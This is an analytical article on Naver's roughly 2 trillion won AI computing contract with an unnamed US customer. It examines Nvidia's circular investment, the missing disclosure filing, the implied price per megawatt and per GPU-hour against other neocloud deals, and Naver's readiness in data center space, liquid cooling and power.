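Critics of the AI boom object that Nvidia gives money to companies that then buy its chips. The money returns to Nvidia as revenue and makes demand for GPUs look stronger than it would if buyers had to raise all of it elsewhere. Newspim's 정 applied this objection to Naver in July, noting that Nvidia had also invested in or guaranteed data center spending by OpenAI and others.

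The Naver deal resembles such a loop. Nvidia invests $1 billion in Naver, which must spend it on the AI factory business, and that business runs on Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia also required Naver to first secure at least $9 billion from other sources, so the investment gave Naver an incentive to arrange a much larger purchase.

Brookfield and the banks are putting up about nine times as much as Nvidia, and they have their own reasons to avoid a project that nobody will use. Hur (2026) stresses in *NVIDIA Was the Only Buyer of Naver Shares* that Brookfield is investing in the project's assets, not in Naver's shares. Asset Co. buys the GPUs with money from Brookfield and the banks, whereas Nvidia's $1 billion goes to Naver, which can spend it on buildings, cooling or staff. Korea Ratings reported that Naver planned to spend almost none of the $1 billion in 2026, a little under half in 2027 and the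 rest from 2028. Some of it could still go on Nvidia chips, because Naver also buys its own GPUs.

Lee Jong-won, a BNK Securities analyst whom 정 quoted, argued that Naver was not short of funds and that it sold the shares to tie itself to Nvidia's supply chain and technology plans. That is a sensible explanation of Naver's motive, but it doesn't answer the objection, because money can return to Nvidia whatever Naver's reason for accepting it.

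Two other links could make the loop larger. Nvidia is a founding partner of Brookfield's Global AI Infrastructure Program, so if Nvidia has invested in that program and the program is funding Asset Co., some of Brookfield's money may have come from Nvidia. Nvidia may also have invested in the US customer, but outsiders can't check this without knowing the customer's name. If neither link exists, the circular part is at most a tenth of the project, and Nvidia did not fund the customer's 2 trillion won of demand.

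### No supply-contract filing has come to light

Companies listed in South Korea must report large sales contracts through DART, an electronic disclosure system. For a large company, the threshold is 2.5 percent of the previous year's sales. Naver's threshold, based on its 2025 sales, is about 301 billion won. The US contract is more than six times that amount and equals about a sixth of Naver's 2025 sales.

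Yet reporters covering the contract have mentioned no such filing from either Naver or Naver Cloud. The published terms come from the earnings call and the press release. A filing may still exist, and only a search of DART could rule it out, since reporters who already had the main figures from the call had little reason to mention one.

Commercial secrecy alone would not explain a missing filing. In 2025 the IT services company LG CNS signed a contract to house Naver Cloud's servers for about eight years. It withheld the price under a confidentiality agreement but still filed the contract, according to ZDNet Korea's *LG CNS, 네이버클라우드와 수천억 데이터센터 계약…상반기 최대 규모*. The filing gave the dates and the site and confirmed that the contract exceeded 2.5 percent of sales, so it was worth at least 149.5 billion won. Naver has announced the value of its contract with the US customer, but no filing is known.

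One possible explanation is that Naver Cloud signed the contract. It is not listed, so the rule may not apply to it in the same way. It does file some documents of its own, including a June report that it had acquired the right to use 1,576 government-owned GPUs, valued at 245.7 billion won, according to 아시아투데이's *네이버클라우드, 정부 GPU 1576장 사용권 확보*.

The 2 trillion won may also be partly an estimate of future use, in which case a company might argue that it had no fixed amount to report. Nothing published supports this explanation over the other explanations, but a filing with a fixed contract value would make it much less likely.

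According to Lee, Naver promised in its August filing to report on the project's progress and main contracts by 31 December 2026, and to immediately disclose any important signing before then. The October agreement with Brookfield met that promise. For the US contract, the most useful details in a year-end filing would be the name of the Naver company that signed it, the start and end dates, and whether the 2 trillion won is a fixed amount.

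## The price implied by the contract and how it compares

Naver's finance chief declined to give a unit price, but the contract's value, size and length are enough to estimate one and judge whether the first customer got a large discount.

### The price per megawatt

Dividing $1.5 billion by 20 MW gives $75 million per megawatt. That is $15 million per megawatt per year if the whole contract runs for five years, and $18.75 million if it runs for four. The term depends on the chip, so the average is probably in between. If half the capacity ran for four years and half for five, the average would be $16.7 million.

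This calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The customer pays for all 20 MW from the start of the term to the end.
- The total covers everything the customer pays for, including storage, support and electricity.
- The exchange rate is November's. At July's, the price would be 9 percent lower.
- Naver's round numbers are close to the exact ones. If the value is within 50 billion won of 2 trillion and the capacity within half a megawatt of 20, rounding changes the price by about 5 percent at most.

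A larger uncertainty is whether the 20 MW is the site's total power or only its IT power, which is the power that reaches the computing equipment. Newspim reports only that the figure is "on a power basis". If cooling and electrical losses add 25 percent to IT power, a site drawing 20 MW has 16 MW for computing, and the customer would be paying $18.75 million to $23.4 million per megawatt of IT power per year.

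The project's 200 MW could mean total site power or IT power alone, so the calculation has to cover both. Naver said in July that the project would use Nvidia's DSX data center design, and Nvidia plans DSX sites around total site power. But Naver is also renting space in other companies' data centers, and landlords usually lease such space by IT power.

### How many GPUs fit into 20 MW?

At $15 million to $18.75 million per megawatt per year, the customer pays $1.71 to $2.14 an hour for each kilowatt it reserves. A simple estimate is that each GPU needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. At that rate, 20 MW powers 10,000 GPUs, which supply 87.6 million GPU-hours a year at $3.42 to $4.28 each.

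Nvidia's specifications suggest that 2 kilowatts per GPU is too low for either chip in the contract. A server with eight B300s draws 14.5 kilowatts, or 1.81 per GPU. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a reference design for large clusters, gives a similar figure of about 56 kilowatts for a rack of 32 GPUs, or 1.75 per GPU. That leaves only about 0.2 of the 2 kilowatts for cooling, storage and the switches that connect the servers.

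In a contract signed in April, Axe Compute (2026), a small US neocloud, reserved 4.8 MW for 2,304 B300s and their storage, or 2.08 kilowatts per GPU. The company does not say whether that includes cooling, but the figure is a reasonable estimate of IT power for a B300 cluster.

Vera Rubin needs considerably more power. NVIDIA gives a maximum of 227 kilowatts for a rack of 72 GPUs, or 3.15 kilowatts per GPU before the wider network and storage. At that rate, 20 MW would power 88 racks with 6,336 GPUs. The server maker Supermicro allows more for the rest of the site in its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, which puts 1,152 GPUs in 5 MW, or 4.34 kilowatts each. At that rate, 20 MW would power 4,608 GPUs.

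Naver Cloud's engineers gave a figure between these two, 3.3 to 4 MW for 1,008 GPUs. They were probably describing Vera Rubin, because 1,008 GPUs fill exactly 14 of its racks. Their figure works out to 3.3 to 4 kW per GPU, or about 5,000 to 6,100 GPUs in 20 MW.

Nvidia's product page gives a more optimistic figure of 40,000 Vera Rubin GPUs in a 100 MW site. That is 2.5 kW per GPU, or 8,000 GPUs in 20 MW. The figure depends on MaxLPS, a combination of site design and software that moves unused power between racks and can fit up to 40 percent more GPUs into the same site power. Nvidia expects MaxLPS to save more in inference than in training, which suits Naver's customer. The full benefit requires a site that can cool racks with 45°C water, and nobody has said whether Naver's can.

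The estimates below assume 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per B300 GPU and 3.3 per Vera Rubin GPU. The last column adds 25 percent for cooling and electrical losses. The lower price in each cell is for a five-year term and the higher price is for a four-year term.

| Chips in the contract | If 20 MW is IT power | If 20 MW is total site power |
|---|---|---|
| All B300 | 9,500 GPUs at $3.60–$4.49 an hour | 7,600 GPUs at $4.49–$5.62 an hour |
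| Half the power for each chip | 7,800 GPUs at $4.39–$5.49 an hour | 6,200 GPUs at $5.49–$6.87 an hour |
| All Vera Rubin | 6,100 GPUs at $5.65–$7.06 an hour | 4,800 GPUs at $7.06–$8.83 an hour |

The contract covers both chips, so the top and bottom rows are limits. With an even split, Naver would supply roughly 6,000 to 8,000 GPUs at an average of $4.40 to $6.90 an hour, which is fewer GPUs at a higher price than in the simple estimate. MaxLPS would narrow the difference. At Nvidia's 2.5 kilowatts of site power, a contract for Vera Rubin alone would cover 8,000 GPUs at $4.28 to $5.35 an hour.

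Naver receives about $1.5 billion in every case. Any claim about the contract's hourly GPU price must be weak, however, since the highest figure in the table is almost two and a half times the lowest. The price per megawatt is the safer basis for comparing contracts because it does not depend on the number of GPUs.

### Other contracts for several years

Few providers disclose the value, length and power of a single contract. The clearest examples come from Axe Compute and IREN, a former cryptocurrency miner. In May, IREN (2026) announced a five-year, $3.4 billion contract to supply Nvidia with computing for its own research. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates the price of IREN's contract with Microsoft from IREN's filings. In July, Axe Compute announced its second large contract, worth over $1.5 billion for more than 9,200 B300s.

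| Provider and customer | Value and term | Capacity | Price per MW per year | Prepayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IREN and Microsoft, 2025 | About $9.7 billion, 5 years | 200 MW of IT power | $9.7 million | About a third of GPU cost |
| IREN and Nvidia, May 2026 | About $3.4 billion, 5 years | About 60 MW, probably site power | $11.3 million, or about $18 million per MW of IT power | None mentioned |
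| Axe Compute and an unnamed customer, April 2026 | About $260 million, 3 years | 4.8 MW | $18.1 million | Yes, plus a deposit |
| Axe Compute and an unnamed customer, July 2026 | Over $1.5 billion, 5 years | About 19 MW, estimated from the number of GPUs | About $15.7 million | Yes, amount not given separately |
| Naver and an unnamed customer, November 2026 | About $1.5 billion, 4–5 years | About 20 MW | $15–18.75 million | Not disclosed |

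All of these prices include the GPUs. Colocation alone costs far less per megawatt and would make Naver's price look absurdly high.

Axe Compute's July contract is the most similar to Naver's. It has about the same value, runs for five years, and gives the customer a cluster meant partly for real-time inference. Its price works out to about $3.72 per GPU-hour. Naver would receive $3.60 per GPU-hour if it supplied only B300s for five years and its 20 MW were IT power.

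Axe Compute's inexperience makes the match less useful. The company used to be a biotechnology firm called Predictive Oncology. It had revenue of only $35,000 in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.9 million in cash at the end of March, according to Barchart's *A $1.5 Billion Reason to Buy Axe Compute Stock* (2026). A customer might well demand a lower price from a provider that has delivered so little. A buyer and a seller did agree on the contract's price, but Axe Compute still has to show that it can supply 9,200 GPUs at that price.

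IREN has more of a record, but its contract with Nvidia is harder to interpret. Cape Fear Advisors concluded that the 60 MW was site power and converted it to IT power using IREN's own ratio of 1.6 to 1. Using IREN's exact figures, it put the price at $18.2 million to $18.7 million per megawatt of IT power per year. At the same time, IREN gave Nvidia rights over up to 30 million IREN shares, valued at $793.4 million. IREN's filings connect those rights with the supply of GPUs. If the rights were a discount on the computing instead, the price would fall to about $14 million.

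Microsoft pays much less than the others. At its price, 20 MW for five years would bring in $970 million, about a third less than Naver's contract. IREN signed with Microsoft in November 2025, before rental prices rose, and Microsoft's credit also made the deal cheaper to finance. IREN borrowed at 6 percent for the Microsoft machines but at 9 percent for a project serving customers without an investment-grade credit rating.

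IREN's other customers are probably a better guide to what an inference company pays. In July, IREN listed the inference companies Fireworks AI and Together AI among its customers. By August it had contracts worth about $4 billion a year for its 2026 capacity, which it put at about 300 MW of IT power. Microsoft accounts for 200 MW and $1.9 billion of that. The remaining 100 MW or so would bring in about $2.1 billion a year, or $21 million per megawatt. The capacity figure is rounded, so the result could easily be $2 million too high or too low, but it agrees with IREN's statement that its recent three-year contracts pay more than $20 million per megawatt.

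Two broader averages also put Naver's price within the usual range. Cape Fear Advisors puts the average for contracts at Nscale, another neocloud, at $13.45 million per megawatt per year. It also cites an estimate by the bank HSBC that large cloud companies such as Microsoft and Google earn $17 million to $18 million per megawatt, although those companies serve many small customers on short contracts.

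### Customers pay more for shorter commitments

The three-year prices are higher than most of the five-year prices, and prices for contracts of a few months are higher still. CoreWeave (2026) said in September that it had signed contracts of three to six months at about $40 million per megawatt per year. It calculates this figure by dividing annualized revenue by the power needed to run the clusters, but doesn't say whether that power includes cooling.

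A provider that rents out its machines for six months at a time would need nine or ten customers in a row to fill five years, so it charges more to cover any gaps between customers and the risk that prices fall.

Contract length explains only part of the price gap, as Cape Fear Advisors acknowledge. The contracts also differ in date, chips and customer, and CoreWeave has renewed some old A100 GPUs for three years at a price normally charged for one. Even so, a gap between $40 million and less than $20 million is too large to ignore when comparing a six-month rental with a five-year one.

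How good the price is for Naver depends partly on the contract's undisclosed termination clause. If the customer has to pay for the full term, $15 million to $18.75 million is in line with other long contracts. If the customer can leave after a year for a small fee, it is getting much of the flexibility of a short contract at a long-contract price.

SpaceX's contracts with the AI developers Anthropic and Google run to 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice after an initial period, so the stated term can mislead. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic pays about $5.27 per GPU-hour and Google about $11.46. HSBC puts the two deals at $22 million to $50 million per megawatt per year, well above what IREN gets from customers committed for five years.

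Older contracts can also hold down a provider's income long after market prices have risen. In the third quarter, CoreWeave had revenue of $3.66 billion and ended with just over 1.7 GW of active power. That is about $8.6 million per megawatt per year, even though it was charging $40 million for new short contracts. The average is a little too low because CoreWeave switched on some of the power during the quarter, and it includes older GPUs. But Naver's customer would still pay roughly twice as much per megawatt as the average CoreWeave customer.

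### GPU rental prices rose during 2026

Published hourly prices mostly cover on-demand rental, where a customer rents a few GPUs and can stop at any time. On 1 October, Nebius raised its on-demand price per GPU-hour from $7.85 to $9.50 for a B300 and from $7.15 to $8.50 for its predecessor, the B200. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) took the figures from a message Nebius sent to its customers.

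Nebius's new B300 price is close to what CoreWeave gets for short contracts. At 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, CoreWeave's $40 million per megawatt per year works out to $9.59 per GPU-hour. CoreWeave does not say which chips these contracts cover, so the match may be partly luck. But the two prices make it plausible that a customer who needed new GPUs in the autumn of 2026 and would not sign a long contract had to pay $9 or $10 per GPU-hour.

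If Naver's contract were entirely for B300s, it would bring in 38 to 59 percent of Nebius's on-demand price. Axe Compute's July customer also gets a steep discount, paying 39 percent of that price. Part of the reason is that a reserved block normally earns money around the clock, while on-demand GPUs stand idle between customers. A GPU rented at $9.50 for 40 percent of the hours in a year brings in an average of $3.80 per hour, about what a five-year customer pays.

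Indexes combine offers from many providers, and they show different price increases. Silicon Data, which tracks GPU prices, bases its index of on-demand B200 rentals on early prices from neoclouds and online marketplaces (Silicon Data, 2025). The index was just under $5 an hour in January 2026 and about $5.50 to $5.80 in August, according to ixbt.com's *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). That is an increase of at least 10 percent, and probably less than 20.

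Ornn Data, another price tracker, recorded a much larger increase. Its B200 rental price rose 120 percent from January to October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which cites the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), which also reports Ornn's data, gives 111 percent. It says the price fell to about 23 percent below its January level in the first quarter, then began to recover in April and May. On those figures, renting a B200 in October cost between two and a half and three times as much as at the low point.

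The indexes disagree partly because of their dates, since other providers besides Nebius also raised prices after August. The indexes may also draw on different offers. Both indexes and the providers' own statements show a rise, but Ornn's doubling doesn't mean that every customer's price doubled.

A more established price source appeared only after Naver's announcement, when S&P Global Energy, part of the same group as the credit rating agency, launched daily US price assessments for four Nvidia GPUs, including the B200 and B300. The assessments will help to track the market from December 2026, but they cover on-demand rentals and rentals that the provider can interrupt, so they won't show what a customer pays for 20 MW over five years.

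Prices in long contracts usually only partly follow hourly rents, because both sides also have to guess what the GPUs will be worth in 2030. For example, Axe Compute's three-year deal in April works out at $4.29 per GPU-hour, including storage, and its five-year deal in July at $3.72, although rents had risen in between.

The direction of prices still matters for Naver because its contract came late in the year. CoreWeave raised prices by about 25 percent across its GPU types in July, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and in August IREN was discussing new contracts at about $25 million per megawatt of IT power. IREN did not say how long those contracts would run, and Naver may have fixed its price months before November. But if Naver agreed its price in the autumn and the 20 MW is IT power, it probably accepted less than a well-known US provider was asking at the time.

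### How much could the other differences matter?

Some terms missing from the comparison, including electricity, would change it very little. A megawatt running all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, so a site that pays $50 more per megawatt-hour than a competitor spends an extra $438,000 a year for each megawatt. That is 2 to 3 percent of Naver's price per megawatt, if Naver pays for the electricity.

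Prepayments matter a little more. IREN's recent customers have paid 45 to 55 percent of the GPU cost in advance. IREN's GPUs for Microsoft cost $29 million per megawatt, so a similar prepayment on 20 megawatts would be about $290 million. If the customer deducted that sum from its bills in five equal annual parts, and the provider would otherwise have borrowed at 9 percent, the prepayment would be worth about $64 million to the provider, or 4 percent of a $1.5 billion contract.

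The customer's credit could matter far more. If an inference company had a one-in-ten chance of failing each year and Naver could never rent the machines to anyone else, Naver would on average collect only about 78 percent of a five-year contract. That would reduce a headline price of $15 million to less than $12 million, not much more than Microsoft pays IREN. This example is deliberately pessimistic, because in a market like that of 2026 Naver could replace the customer quickly, perhaps at a higher price. But a customer is most likely to fail when demand for AI computing is weak, and that is also when replacements are hardest to find.

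According to The Korea Times, Choi said Naver wanted long contracts with major customers but would also add fast-growing AI companies, to depend less on any one client and earn higher margins. IREN's experience suggests that smaller companies pay more per megawatt, though part of the difference compensates for the greater risk that they will fail before their contracts end.

Service levels are harder to quantify. IREN provides Nvidia with a managed service, including software to run the cluster, whereas other customers take bare machines and manage them themselves. Promising to keep more of the machines available also costs the provider money, because it has to hold spare GPUs. Without Naver's service terms, there is no way to tell whether its customer is paying for a basic service or an expensive one.

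The difference in chips complicates the comparison most. Axe Compute's two contracts and IREN's with Nvidia are for Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, while an unknown part of Naver's is for the newer Vera Rubin. Nvidia says Vera Rubin can produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as an earlier Blackwell system. That is the manufacturer's best case for one model and workload, but even a doubling would be valuable to a company that sells tokens. Naver should therefore be able to charge more per megawatt for Vera Rubin than for B300s. If much of the 20 MW is Vera Rubin, a price in line with Blackwell contracts would be rather low.

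### An ordinary price for a long contract

Naver's price looks ordinary for a commitment of four to five years. If the 20 MW is IT power, the price of $15 million to $18.75 million per MW per year is well above what Microsoft and Nscale's customers pay, close to the price in Axe Compute's five-year contract, and at or below what Nvidia pays IREN. If the 20 MW is total site power, the price is somewhat high for a long contract and about the same as in IREN's recent three-year contracts. However, the share of Vera Rubin and the rise in prices during 2026 are both reasons to think the price was slightly favorable to the customer.

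Naver probably did not win this contract by charging half the going rate for long commitments. Even the lowest estimate, which uses July's exchange rate and a five-year term, is $13.7 million per megawatt per year, about 40 percent more than Microsoft pays IREN. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out a discount or premium of 10 or 20 percent.

An early exit right would change this judgment more than any other undisclosed term, because customers who could leave early were paying over $20 million per megawatt. The most useful technical detail would be the number of GPUs of each type. With that number, estimates of the price per GPU-hour would vary only with the length of the contract, by about 25 percent. They now range from $3.60 to $8.83.

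## Evidence that Naver can deliver the computing

Naver earns the contract price only if the machines work, and no part of its AI factory was in commercial service when it announced the deal. The company plans to open 55 MW of capacity in the first half of 2027, then reach 100 MW by the end of that year and 200 MW in 2028. Lee reported that Naver called these dates tentative in its August filing and said that data center sites, permits, power and the global supply of equipment could delay them. Naver had not changed them by late November.

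### Where the 200 MW would go

GAK Sejong, which Naver opened in November 2023, can draw 135 MW from the grid, expandable to 270 MW, according to 최 (2026), in *[아이포럼 2026] 류준석 네이버클라우드 기술리더 "GPU 확보 다음은 효율적 운영·확장*. In August, Choi Soo-yeon told analysts that one of the campus's two sites was complete and that Naver was using about a third of the completed site's capacity (Lee (2026), in *Naver*). If the 135 MW serves that site, about 90 MW was still free. Cooling and electrical losses would use some of that, leaving perhaps 72 MW for computing, which is enough for the first 55 MW but far short of 200 MW.

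Yet in July Naver said it would build all 200 MW at GAK Sejong, and NVIDIA described the project in similar terms. Two weeks later, Choi said Naver would mostly rent space to reach 200 MW quickly and had already secured the vast majority of it. Her account is more believable because it is more recent and fits the building's capacity.

By November, Naver had contracts for more than 200 MW of data center capacity, according to The Korea Times. The company has not published a list of sites. Asia Today reported in July that Naver rented GPU space at about 20 locations. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud to Launch Subscription-Based GPU Business Powered by AI Infrastructure* places the rented data centers around Seoul and in the Chungcheong and Gyeongnam regions. ZDNet Korea and Han's (2026) *LG Corp. and Naver Cloud Proactively Adopt Next-Generation ‘Liquid Cooling’* identify two of them, Jukjeon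 and Samsong.

| Site | Known capacity | Liquid cooling |
|---|---|---|
| GAK Sejong (Naver's own) | 135 MW from the grid, about a third of the completed site in use in August | Planned for the second and third phases |
| Samsong (rented) | 80 MW for the whole building, Naver's share undisclosed | Due by 2027, for GPUs that the government owns |
| Jukjeon (rented until May 2033) | Part of one building | Undisclosed |
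| Other rented sites | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

A lease secures floor space and power, but the room may still lack the cooling that the newest GPUs need. According to 최, Naver Cloud engineer Choi Min-guk said at the November briefing that converting an air-cooled room later means reworking both its power and its cooling. The 200 MW claim would be much stronger if Naver said how much of the space is ready for liquid cooling and when it can move in. Landlords' filings could provide a partial check, since LG CNS had to disclose the Jukjeon lease.

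The schedule is also fast by Naver's standards. Naver took almost three years to fill a third of the completed Sejong site, or roughly 45 MW if the 135 MW serves that site. It now has to bring 55 MW online within eleven months of Choi's August statement. The comparison is a little unfair, because Naver filled Sejong as its own services grew and had no outside customer waiting.

### Which site will serve the US customer?

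Naver has not said where it will install the Vera Rubin machines. They will probably go to GAK Sejong, where Naver Cloud was already building the infrastructure for them in November, according to 강 (2026), in *GPU 1008장 45평에”…네이버클라우드, '베라 루빈'에 맞춰 서버실 다시 짠다*.

강 adds that the B300s could go elsewhere because air cooling is still sufficient for them. A year earlier, Roh Sang-min, the head of GAK Sejong, said that B200 and B300 servers require liquid cooling, according to The Korea Times (2025). These accounts probably differ because Nvidia sells the B300 both in air-cooled servers of eight GPUs and in denser, liquid-cooled racks.

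Air cooling takes up a lot of room. Han reports that conventional systems can remove about 20 to 30 kilowatts of heat per rack, which allows at most two eight-GPU servers. Naver would need 63 such racks for 1,008 B300s, compared with 14 racks for the same number of Vera Rubin GPUs. But it could start the contract with B300s in an ordinary rented room while it finished the liquid-cooled rooms at Sejong.

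### A record of 4,000 GPUs in one cluster

Naver Cloud has run Nvidia GPUs since 2016, starting with the P40 and P4 and continuing through the A100, H100 and H200, according to 한. In July, Asia Today reported that Naver Cloud had about 100,000 in operation, the most in South Korea. The largest single cluster had about 4,000.

The cluster size is better evidence of Naver's readiness than the total of 100,000 GPUs, which counts an old 70-watt T4 the same as a 700-watt H200. Naver has also used many of its GPUs for its own services, including video encoding. That gave it practice in keeping machines running, but an outside customer can demand credits or cancel when the machines stop.

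Naver is not the only South Korean company with a large GPU cluster, although Asia Today described it as the only one offering GPU-as-a-service on a large scale. Digital Today reports that a rival, NHN Cloud, has built a liquid-cooled system for a government program with about 4,000 GPUs in a single cluster, which matches the size of Naver's largest.

The US contract probably covers 6,000 to 10,000 GPUs, one and a half to two and a half times Naver's largest cluster.

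Larger clusters are harder to run mainly because parts fail more often. Suppose each GPU, with its share of cables, memory and power supplies, fails once every five years on average. A cluster of 4,000 then has a failure about every 11 hours, and a cluster of 10,000 about every four and a half hours. In a training job that uses the whole cluster, one failure can stop every GPU until the software restarts from its last saved state. If each restart takes half an hour, the smaller cluster loses between 4 and 5 percent of its time and the larger one 11 percent. The network also becomes harder to manage, because a larger cluster needs more layers of switches and one slow link can slow down all the machines.

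Inference avoids most of this because the customer can divide 10,000 GPUs into many independent groups. If one rack fails, the software sends new requests to the others. Naver Cloud is planning its server rooms in blocks that suit this arrangement. Each block has 14 racks of 72 GPUs and six racks of network equipment (한 (2026), in *GPU는 촘촘하게, 운영은 똑똑하게…네이버클라우드 AI 팩토리 청사진*). Five or six blocks would use the full 20 MW. Unless the customer also wants to train large models, Naver may never need to run more than about 1,000 GPUs as one cluster.

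The limit of 4,000 would matter more for the next contracts. Observer reports that Naver is also negotiating with large model developers. They may want a cluster for training. Naver's lack of experience with Vera Rubin is a bigger worry than the limit for the first customer.

### Why Vera Rubin needs liquid cooling

Almost all the electricity a GPU uses turns into heat. When Naver Cloud installed A100s in 2020, one server drew more than 6 kilowatts, nearly all of the 6.6 kilowatts then available to a rack. A Vera Rubin rack draws more than 200 kilowatts.

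Fans would have to push about 17 cubic meters of air through the rack every second to remove 200 kilowatts of heat, if the air warmed by 10°C. The front of a rack measures little more than a square meter, so the air would have to move at the speed of a strong wind. About five liters of water a second can remove the same heat, because water absorbs some 3,500 times as much heat as an equal volume of air for the same rise in temperature.

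In direct liquid cooling, technicians fix a metal plate with narrow channels onto each chip. Pumps push coolant through the channels, where it picks up heat, and then to a heat exchanger, where the heat passes into a separate water circuit. The coolant returns to the chips, and the water carries the heat to cooling equipment outside the server room. Keeping the circuits separate prevents dirt in the building's water from blocking the channels.

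The cooling system has to keep the right pressure and flow at every rack. The chips produce so much heat in so little space that they have to slow down or shut off soon after a pump stops. Ryu Jun-seok, who leads technical work at GAK Sejong, said that changing one setting could raise server temperatures by 5 to 10 degrees, 최 reported. Naver Cloud has developed software that checks the server rooms every minute and recommends cooling settings, which an operator must approve. It plans to introduce this software in the first quarter of 2027, when the new machines should be arriving.

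Naver Cloud has worked on liquid cooling for about three years. It built a 400-kilowatt test bed at Sejong, tried equipment from seven suppliers and used the results to write three technical standards. That is serious preparation, but 400 kilowatts is less than two Vera Rubin racks use at maximum power. If the first 55 MW all went to Vera Rubin racks, Naver would need to cool about 240 of them.

Naver Cloud may get some practice at a larger scale at Samsong, where it and LG CNS are installing liquid cooling so that Naver Cloud can run the government's Vera Rubin GPUs. They expect to finish by 2027. The lessons will come in time for the US customer only if Samsong opens before the site that serves that customer.

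### Why power can reach twice the rated figure

Kim Byung-jun warned that a cluster can briefly draw 1.5 to 2 times its rated power. A GPU's control circuits keep its average draw near the rated limit, but they take a moment to react, so the draw can jump past the limit when a heavy calculation begins. These jumps mostly even out when thousands of GPUs are doing unrelated work, because they come at different moments, but they coincide when one large job starts on all the GPUs.

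Circuit breakers and backup power must handle a short peak in power use almost immediately, while cooling systems have some time to absorb it. Naver Cloud divides its backup supply into four systems and normally loads each to no more than 75 percent, so that three can carry the load if the fourth fails. If its engineers calculated the 75 percent from the equipment's rated power, a peak of 1.5 times that power would briefly push all four systems to about 113 percent of capacity. They can avoid this by leaving more spare capacity, adding batteries or capacitors to cover short peaks, or starting the machines in groups.

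Naver Cloud's ten years of measurements should help here, although they come from older GPUs. The first customer's workload also puts relatively little strain on the power system, because requests from many users arrive at different times. Dangerous moments are more likely when a whole block restarts after an outage or during tests before service begins.

### The months between installation and service

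Finance chief Kim Hee-chul's estimate of two to three months between installation and service allows for a lot of testing. The usual steps are:

1. Technicians fill the cooling circuits, flush out dirt and check every joint for leaks under pressure.
2. They switch on the racks one by one, install the control software and replace parts that arrived faulty.
3. They test the cables and switches that connect the racks, because a damaged cable may still work but slow down a job.
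4. They run every GPU at full load for days, since weak parts often fail early.
5. They start large jobs across a whole block to check that power and cooling keep up.
6. The customer runs its own models and accepts the machines.

Faults found in later steps can require repeating earlier ones, so a new type of rack may well take longer than a familiar one.

Accounts of the wait differ slightly. *네이버, 2조원대 AI 팩토리 첫 계약…AI 에이전트·물류로 사업 확장* (정, 2026) puts the wait at about two months from the arrival of the equipment. Asia Today reported that Naver was aiming in July to start service less than one month after securing resources. That was a goal, perhaps based on standard air-cooled servers, so Kim's later estimate is more reliable.

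If the work after installation takes two to three months, Naver must install the last of the first 55 MW by the end of April 2027, and preferably by the end of March. Missing that date would not be disastrous for this contract, because it needs only 20 of the 55 MW and Naver could give the US customer the first machines that work. For each month that the full 20 MW is late, Naver would lose or have to postpone about 37 billion won of revenue.

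### Is liquid-cooled space scarce enough to help Naver?

Choi argues that the shortage of data centers with liquid cooling for Vera Rubin could strengthen Naver's position, according to UA.News. Naver says it has secured much of the liquid-cooled capacity available in South Korea, and Choi told analysts that the company's advantage is how quickly it can put new chips into use.

According to Han, Vera Rubin is expected to improve inference performance about 3.3 times over Blackwell Ultra, the B300's generation. An inference company that gets the new chips several months before its competitors can serve more users with the same power, or charge less.

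But Naver will not be early by world standards. On 17 November, Nvidia said that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were already running Vera Rubin racks, Observer reports. Naver Cloud was still building its own in late November, and they will not open until 2027. Naver's control of the liquid-cooled space in South Korea helps it compete with NHN Cloud and other domestic companies, but a US company can also rent in Texas or Norway.

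Nvidia's statement does not show whether the customer had a better option, though. Google and Microsoft may need those racks for their own services or for customers who reserved them earlier, so the customer may not have been able to rent them. The contract would be stronger evidence of a shortage if the customer had paid well above the usual price for a long commitment, but it probably did not.

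Competitors can also add liquid cooling to existing buildings, or a landlord with spare power could do it for them. LG CNS and Naver Cloud announced the Samsong installation in August 2026 and plan to complete it in 2027, so the work should take about six to 18 months.

Much more data center capacity may become available later. GS Group, a South Korean conglomerate, broke ground in November on a 2.4-gigawatt data center campus in the eastern city of Donghae, according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026). The company aims to open the first phase in 2029. Even half of the campus would have six times the capacity of Naver's 200 MW project. Naver's head start could therefore help it sell capacity in 2027 and 2028, but capacity may no longer be scarce when the first contract ends in 2031 or 2032.

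### Why run an American company's inference in Korea?

Besides an early delivery date or a good price, the customer may have chosen South Korea because the customer has clients in Asia. Data typically takes about 30 milliseconds to travel from Seoul to Tokyo and back, so the Korean machines could serve Japanese users well. Sikander Rashid, who leads AI infrastructure at Brookfield, argues that companies and governments increasingly want "sovereign" computing, which is under their own country's control. He has an interest in saying so because he is financing the project, but a US inference company could use Korean machines to win Korean clients who don't want their data to leave the country. The same preference works against Naver with American banks or government agencies that insist on processing their data in the US.

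Distance is less of an obstacle than it might seem. San Francisco is about 9,000 kilometers from Seoul, and light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a round trip takes at least 90 milliseconds. Cables do not follow the shortest route and network equipment adds delay, so 120 to 150 milliseconds is more typical. Users on the US East Coast wait longer.

A delay of about 0.14 seconds matters little for a chatbot. The software sends tokens to the user as the model produces them, so the answer starts later but then appears at the same speed. If the model takes 10 seconds to write the answer, the delay adds about 1.4 percent to the total time. The delay does not matter for jobs that can run overnight, such as summarizing a million documents.

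Delay is a bigger problem for software agents, which may call the model dozens of times in a row and use tools in the United States between calls. Fifty calls would add about seven seconds, which hardly matters in a twenty-minute task but would be annoying in a thirty-second one. Delay matters most in live voice conversation, where people normally leave gaps of only about 200 milliseconds, and in tools that complete code as a programmer types. An operator with machines on both continents can keep those requests in the United States and send the rest to Korea.

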